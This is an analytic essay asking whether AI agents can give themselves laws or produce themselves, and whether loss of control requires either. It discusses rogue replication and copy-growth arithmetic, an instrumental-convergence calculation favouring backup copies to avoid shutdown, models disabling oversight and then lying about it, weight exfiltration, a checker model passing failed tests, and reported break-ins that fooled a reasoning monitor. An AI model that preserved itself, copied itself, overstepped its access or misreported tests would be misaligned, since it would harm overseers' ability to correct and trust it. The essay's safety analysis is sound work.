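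An agent whose laws were written by someone else may still be able to give itself laws, though. People get most of their principles from parents, schools and religions, but they can still examine them and accept some as binding. It also doesn't matter much that the agent can't edit its constitution. Kant didn't think people could change the content of the moral law, and a citizen who can't amend her country's constitution can still judge whether it is just. An agent that could edit its constitution, and relaxed the ban on deception whenever its income fell, would have more control over its laws but be further from legislating for itself.

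Whether an agent can give itself laws depends on whether it could find a reason for a law and withhold its assent if it found none. One could test this by adding a bad law, such as a ban on repairing web shops that belong to foreigners. An agent that followed this ban as readily as the ban on harm, and defended it just as well, would be obeying laws rather than giving them to itself.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that Kantian ethics gives its followers reason not to create Kantian machines. A machine that can only follow its makers' rules lacks the freedom that Kant thought morality requires. If it has that freedom, its makers may be treating it merely as a means, which Kant forbids. This would be a serious worry for the jobbing agent if it could legislate for itself, since its developer built it to earn money.

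Others think Kant's ethics can be useful for AI even if machines never give themselves laws. Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that developers could align AI within a Kantian framework without making it a moral agent. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she thinks transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, have a mechanism that does the same job as practical judgment.

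The jobbing agent could, for instance, consider taking a deposit for work it knows it can't finish. It could work out that customers would stop paying deposits if every seller did this, and turn the job down for that reason. Its customers would be as safe as if it had acted from duty, just as a shopkeeper's customers are safe if he is reliably honest, whatever his motive.

### What would count as evidence?

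The most promising evidence that an agent can give itself laws would be that it keeps to a principle even when doing so means it will stop running. Suppose the jobbing agent has $30 left, enough to run for one day. Someone offers it $500 to build a fake bank website for stealing passwords, and no other work is available. The agent refuses, its money runs out, and it stops. Its need to keep running can't explain the refusal, because that need was a reason to take the job.

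Training and instructions could easily explain an agent's refusal to commit fraud. Developers train models to refuse it, and Automaton's constitution explicitly tells the agent to accept the consequences. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles that people have written. Developers then train the model to produce the revised answers, and a second model, trained on the same principles, supplies further feedback. A model trained this way would probably refuse and explain its refusal well. It can even appear to examine itself, because it has practised criticising its own answers.

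A refusal to build the fake website would be only weak evidence that an agent legislates for itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-legislating agent would refuse 95% of the time and an agent that merely had good training would refuse 90% of the time. A refusal should then raise a 10% credence that the agent legislates for itself to only about 10.5%. If the test instead involved a principle that training had done little to encourage, and the rates were 60% and 20%, a refusal should raise the credence to 25%. The second test is more informative even though a self-legislating agent would pass it less often.

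| Behaviour | What else could explain it | What would make it better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops running rather than commit fraud | Training or instructions against fraud | The principle is one that neither its training nor its instructions favoured |
| Gives good reasons for a principle | It learned the arguments from human writing | It changes what it does when someone refutes a reason, but not when someone merely rewords the question |
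| Rejects a principle it was given | Pressure from a user, or a conflicting instruction | It rejects bad principles and keeps good ones, whoever supplied them |
| Applies a rule to itself | Fear of being caught, or training for consistency | It does so when this costs it money and it has no sign that anyone is watching |

Researchers could also give different principles to copies of the same agent. They might tell half the copies to admit their mistakes to customers and the other half to hide any mistake a customer is unlikely to notice, then ask every copy to examine its rule. If both groups endorsed the rules they were given, that would be very little evidence that the agent can give itself laws. If both groups settled on honesty, the evidence would be stronger, but the result could still come from training, because the copies share a model that developers have probably trained to be honest.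 To rule this out, the researchers would have to train a model to favour concealment and see whether it ever reasoned its way out, much as some people who grow up among thieves come to think that theft is wrong.

The experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of Anthropic's systems shows why it matters what an agent gives up for a principle. The model had learned that the company would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, so one could describe it as standing by a principle. But Anthropic had trained it to refuse such requests, and a successful copy would have preserved both the model and its principle. Accepting deletion to keep to the principle would be stronger evidence that a model was acting on it, because self-preservation would favor the opposite choice.

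It would be unfair to demand proof that an agent gives itself laws, since Kant thought that nobody could be certain, even in their own case, that they had acted from duty alone and not from some hidden self-interest. He argued instead from the point of view of someone making a decision, and held that a being that can't act except "under the idea of freedom" is free for practical purposes. People have to deliberate as if the choice were open to them, and they assume that others do the same. A language model also writes out its options before choosing between them, but it has learned from many examples of human deliberation, so it would probably produce such text whether or not it regarded the choice as open.

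Some sceptical claims are easier to check. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that communication involves reflecting on one's norms and being ready to revise them. It argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents because they adapt to what users write without such reflection. If that is right, an agent should abandon its principles about as readily when users persist as when they offer good arguments. Researchers could test this by trying both persistence and good arguments on an agent and comparing how often each changes what it does.

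## Does losing control of AI require self-production or self-legislation?

The jobbing agent doesn't build its own hardware, and there is no evidence that it can give itself laws. Whether this is reassuring depends on the assumptions behind the arguments about losing control. It may sound reassuring because a system with neither property seems to be just a tool, which people can stop using.

The people who make these arguments don't share a definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear common one in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, even though Californian and European rules already cover the risk. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a broader definition,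 which covers any inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and anything a model does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If an agent stole from a customer and its host switched it off the next day, only OpenAI's definition would apply.

### How it might happen

The threat model closest to the jobbing agent is "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues credit METR, which also proposed the 2023 definition of autonomous replication, with introducing this model in 2024. Stopping such agents means disabling every copy, so nobody can contain them at a single point.

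METR has since studied whether AIs could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses this 2026 work. The suggested motive is an ordinary result of training, which rewards models for solving problems very aggressively or for convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for losing control:

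1. AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control.
2. They tend to use those capabilities in ways that do undermine it.
3. People deploy them where they have, or can get, the access they need to cause harm.

Replication is one of seven capabilities on their list, which also includes deception, persuasion and evading oversight. They define all seven by what a system observably does, without assuming it is conscious.

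A system might meet the second condition because someone instructed it to, or because training gave it a goal nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its behaviour no longer matched what the researchers wanted, but it hadn't examined and rejected their goal.

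*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds two other routes to losing control. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, which could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", or AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence until people had little say. The document, from August 2026, says current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. It also cites Conway's agents as already earning money to keep themselves running, although there is little public record of their earnings.

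### Replication in companies' safety policies

AI companies used to treat replication as a warning sign in its own right. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy referred to "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. According to Air and colleagues, that ability originally triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that no longer triggered them, and in February 2026 the company removed replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the 2024 version for not addressing models that steal their own weights or scheme against their developers.

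Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research. The fourth concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, where people rely on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic worries that such a system could commit sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by manipulating the training of its successors. The system would not need to copy itself to do this.

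Anthropic gives two reasons for its present approach. It can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and it won't commit to following its most ambitious recommendations if its competitors don't. Both reasons apply to every kind of risk, so they don't explain why replication in particular lost its place.

OpenAI made a similar change when it updated its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The announcement put autonomous replication among the "research categories", which could pose severe risks but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The Decoder reports that a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. As a research category, replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

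In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company can't protect itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail, especially when it comes to replication. Later experiments partly support him. Researchers have now measured copying many times, and the best agents succeed in most attempts against weakly protected servers, but the severity of the resulting harm is still much harder to estimate.

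Part of the idea reappears in OpenAI's governance framework, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Its highest tier for loss of control includes models that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that Google DeepMind has also committed to assessing capabilities that could help a model undermine human control.

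### What the arguments assume

None of these changes depended on whether an agent makes its own parts or chooses its own principles. The arguments themselves hardly use either idea:

| Argument | What has to be true | Needs self-production? | Needs self-legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue replication | Agents get resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown | No | No |
| The three conditions | Systems can undermine control, tend to do so and have the necessary access | No | No |
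| Sabotage from inside a company | People rely on a misaligned model that can act covertly | No | No |
| Invasive agents | People release goal-directed agents that can keep themselves running | No | No |
| Gradual loss of influence | People let AI systems take over more and more decisions | No | No |
| Self-reproducing machines | Machines take energy from their surroundings and make their own replacements | Yes | No |

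Hossaini makes the last argument. The first and fourth arguments depend on the agent maintaining itself to some degree, since an agent that never paid for or took over a computer would soon stop running.

In some cases, the harmful goal comes entirely from the person using the system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment and points out that a misused system may work exactly as its designers intended. If a criminal launched the jobbing agent with instructions to steal and keep running, it could become impossible to stop because it followed those instructions well.

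### Survival as a means to other goals

Most of the arguments do require the system to keep acting when people want it to stop. Enactivists would explain this by an organism's need to maintain itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a different reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the hypothetical example of a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to copy itself and acquire resources, since both could help it play more chess.

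The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, including survival, resources and keeping their goals unchanged. They don't have to value any of these for its own sake.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance that an agent will be shut down if it does nothing, and q the chance if it takes some precaution. Let V be how much of its goal it would achieve by continuing, and c the cost of the precaution in the same units. The precaution is worthwhile if:

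(p − q) × V > c

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hosting company will close the jobbing agent's account, which would end its business. A backup copy elsewhere costs $200 and cuts the chance that the business ends to 2%. If the agent expects to earn a surplus of $3,650 over the next year, the backup is worth 0.18 × $3,650, or $657, ignoring what the backup itself would earn and spend. That is more than $200, so the agent should make the backup. If the developer has told the agent to retire after a month, and it expects to earn only $300 in that time, the backup is worth $54 and the agent shouldn't make it.

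The calculation is the same if V is measured in chess games. A bacterium, by contrast, needs energy whether or not it has a further job to finish.

Critics doubt that this reasoning applies as widely as Omohundro and Bostrom thought. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that AI systems, which didn't evolve, needn't have one. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings a will to live, but not to Omohundro, whose robot has no instinct and merely works out that being switched off would stop it playing chess. Hossaini similarly objects that intelligence doesn't motivate behaviour by itself, which is true, but a developer's instruction can provide the goal.

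In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found some bias towards preserving their desires and keeping more choices open, but no general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources. He concluded that the convergence thesis gives at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

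The objections show that survival isn't useful for every goal. An agent with a short task has little reason to prolong its existence, and designers can make accepting shutdown part of the goal. But the objections give little reassurance about the jobbing agent, because its goal is open-ended and it has been instructed to keep running.

There is some experimental evidence that a strong goal can lead a model to undermine oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The wording of the instruction probably explains some of this behavior.

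### When copying outpaces removal

Qu and colleagues give a condition for a line of agents to persist: new copies must start faster than people remove old ones. Suppose that each jobbing agent adds 0.05 copies a day, or one every 20 days, as it would if it saved $10 a day and a copy cost $200. If a copy lasts L days on average, the expected number after t days is:

starting number × e^((0.05 − 1/L) × t)

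The outcome depends heavily on how long copies last:

| Average life of a copy | New copies it makes in that time | What happens to the total | Expected number after a year, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5 | Doubles every 42 days | About 44,000 |
| 20 days | 1 | Stays level | 100 |
| 15 days | 0.75 | Halves every 42 days | Less than 1 |
| 10 days | 0.5 | Halves every 14 days | Practically none |

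The jobbing agent would probably never reach 44,000 copies, because it would run short of customers first. A worm that took over computers would face different limits, such as running out of vulnerable machines.

The average also doesn't show how much depends on luck at the start. If each copy has a constant daily chance of failing or copying itself, a line that starts with a single agent has a two-in-three chance of dying out, even when copies last 30 days on average. A line that starts with ten has less than a 2% chance. Finding the first few copies therefore matters much more than finding the same number later. Even if the number of copies halved every 42 days, a thousand copies would still take more than a year to fall to one, and they could do a lot of harm in that time.

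This calculation does not include who makes the chips or who sets the goal. Manufacturers affect the price of a server, which affects how quickly an agent can afford a copy. But if copies appeared and failed at the same rates, a line of agents that built its own hardware would grow no faster than one that rented it. Nor would agents that chose their goal after careful reflection multiply faster than agents that were given it in a text file.

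Some experts think defenders will succeed in removing such agents. Bengio and colleagues report the view that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The calculation above may understate the defenders' chances, because it treats each copy's failure as independent. A hosting company that learned to recognise the agent could close hundreds of its accounts in an afternoon. Qu and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns of automated server rental, making fully automated transactions more costly, and checking whether customers are human.

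They nevertheless expect self-sovereign agents to survive centralised control, because agents can spread across providers and countries. They argue that control affects how common such agents are but not whether any exist. Their own condition, however, supports the sceptics more than this argument does. If people consistently remove copies faster than new ones appear, a line dies out no matter how many countries it has reached, although somebody could always launch another. The disagreement is mostly about how long copies would last against people trying to remove them, which nobody has measured.

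### A worm, a model that stays put and four break-ins

Ordinary computer worms show that people can lose control of software that neither produces itself nor gives itself laws. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that copied itself far more aggressively than he intended and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Twenty years later, the Conficker worm infected millions of machines. Companies and researchers worked together to block the channels through which its makers could send it instructions, but it remained on hundreds of thousands of computers years afterwards.

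Hossaini places computer viruses on the border between the physical and the organic. He says that, as far as anyone knows, they don't mutate spontaneously, and warns that they could become dangerously unpredictable if they did. The AI worm built by Guan and colleagues works out a different attack for each machine, so it has some of the unpredictability Hossaini warned about, even though it doesn't mutate or make hardware.

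A misaligned model could also cause a loss of control without leaving its company's servers. Suppose a company uses a model to check the safety tests of its next model, and training has inadvertently taught the checker to favour results that let projects go ahead. The checker quietly marks some failed tests as passes. The company pays for the checker's electricity, replaces its broken chips and could switch it off at any time, but sees no reason to. The growth calculation doesn't apply here, because one copy is enough to cause the loss of control.

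METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. That case has to be about the models' abilities, their tendencies and the company's safeguards, so showing that the models couldn't build a chip would not have supported it.

Real events in 2026 provide a further test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its first report covered three of them, in which the models' task was to find a secret piece of information hidden on another machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

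In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. It needed an email address to register. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for an email account. When this failed, it used a free disposable address. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

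Like Omohundro's chess robot, Mythos 5 sought money to help with an assigned task. But it didn't try to build up savings or secure its own future. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

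An internal research model did stop during its own incident, once it realised its target was real. However, when Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. Even if it stopped on principle the first time, this inconsistency makes the stop poor evidence of self-legislation.

The incidents were not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people could still stop the models. But the incidents show that oversight can fail even if a model isn't trying to defeat it. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

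In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This improvement matters for control, although the newer models are no more or less self-producing than Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

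### The case for fearing self-producing machines

In a 2025 paper in the biology journal *Organisms*, Hossaini argues that machines might become dangerous well before they became very intelligent, if they could take energy from their surroundings and produce their own replacements. He considers this the real danger and thinks arguments about ever more intelligent AI overlook it. He argues that independent, self-interested agency comes from metabolism and has been observed only in living things. Bacteria and slime moulds evolved effective ways of surviving long before any organism could reason.

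Hossaini supports this with examples of capable behaviour that needs little thought. Bees can solve counting tasks without any concept of number by flying past a target in a particular way. A simple robot with limited vision and memory learned to avoid obstacles because its body and surroundings made the task easier. He worries that engineers who connect machines to their environments in such ways could create this danger by accident.

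He is right that intelligence isn't necessary for widespread harm. But he compares such machines to invasive species, and his examples include smallpox, which is caused by a virus. By his own account, viruses can't process energy outside a cell and aren't alive. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century by reproducing in their cells. If a virus can do that, something that copies itself using other people's computers could also be dangerous.

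The safeguards he proposes would work better against some threats than others. Besides restricting energy-seeking machines, he would audit the energy use of digital systems and search the internet for anomalous flows of energy and information. An audit might find a worm running on stolen graphics chips. It would be less likely to catch the jobbing agent, whose electricity use looks like any other customer's, or a misaligned model doing its assigned work on a company's servers.

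His comparison with evolution does identify a danger that people can miss when agents' goals are fixed. Suppose some copies of the jobbing agent change their notes in a way that makes them copy themselves 0.06 times a day instead of 0.05, and pass the changed notes on. If both kinds start in equal numbers and last equally long, the faster kind will outnumber the other by about 38 to 1 after a year. The average agent would then copy itself more often, even though no agent had decided that spreading was good. This requires agents to pass on their differences when they copy themselves, which software can do without producing its own hardware.

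### What each property would change

Self-production would mainly affect how long an escaped system could keep running without human support. People could in principle stop today's agents by withdrawing maintenance, but that wouldn't stop a system that rebuilt its own hardware.

But withdrawing maintenance would be a last resort, because people depend on the same data centres and power grids. As long as companies keep those running for their own purposes, an agent can use them too. It might also pay for physical help. Qu and colleagues describe a platform called RentaHuman, through which agents can already hire people. An agent that hired technicians to repair its servers would still depend on people, but those people might not know or mind that they were helping it escape control.

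Dependence on people could also give a system a reason not to harm them, since its servers would eventually fail without technicians. This offers some protection against a system that plans for the distant future, but little against one that is reckless or whose goal is short-term.

Self-legislation would affect whether a system could reject its goals, and might make it safer. If a criminal told the jobbing agent to steal from its customers and it refused because it had concluded that stealing was wrong, its good behaviour wouldn't depend on the criminal's instructions or on whether theft was profitable.

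The same ability could make another system more dangerous. An agent trained to accept shutdown might examine that rule too and decide that it had no good reason to obey. People have reasoned their way to bad principles, and an agent could too. An agent acting on a principle might also be harder to deter than one pursuing profit, because the threat of losing money wouldn't stop it.

Self-legislation also matters for moral responsibility. It makes sense to blame someone for breaking a promise partly because they could have recognised a reason to keep it. An AI agent that could recognise such reasons might deserve some blame for what it did. If it couldn't, the blame would belong to the people who built, launched or negligently ignored it.

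Legal responsibility doesn't have to depend on the same distinction. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited form of legal personality that would let courts sue an agent, fine it, or require it to carry insurance, without giving it human-like rights. Companies already have legal personality for practical reasons. Developers might use the agent to avoid liability themselves, so Qu and colleagues favour making its funds available for compensation while keeping people liable if they materially enabled or profited from its deployment. Self-legislation wouldn't necessarily excuse the developer either, since employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even though the employees can think for themselves.
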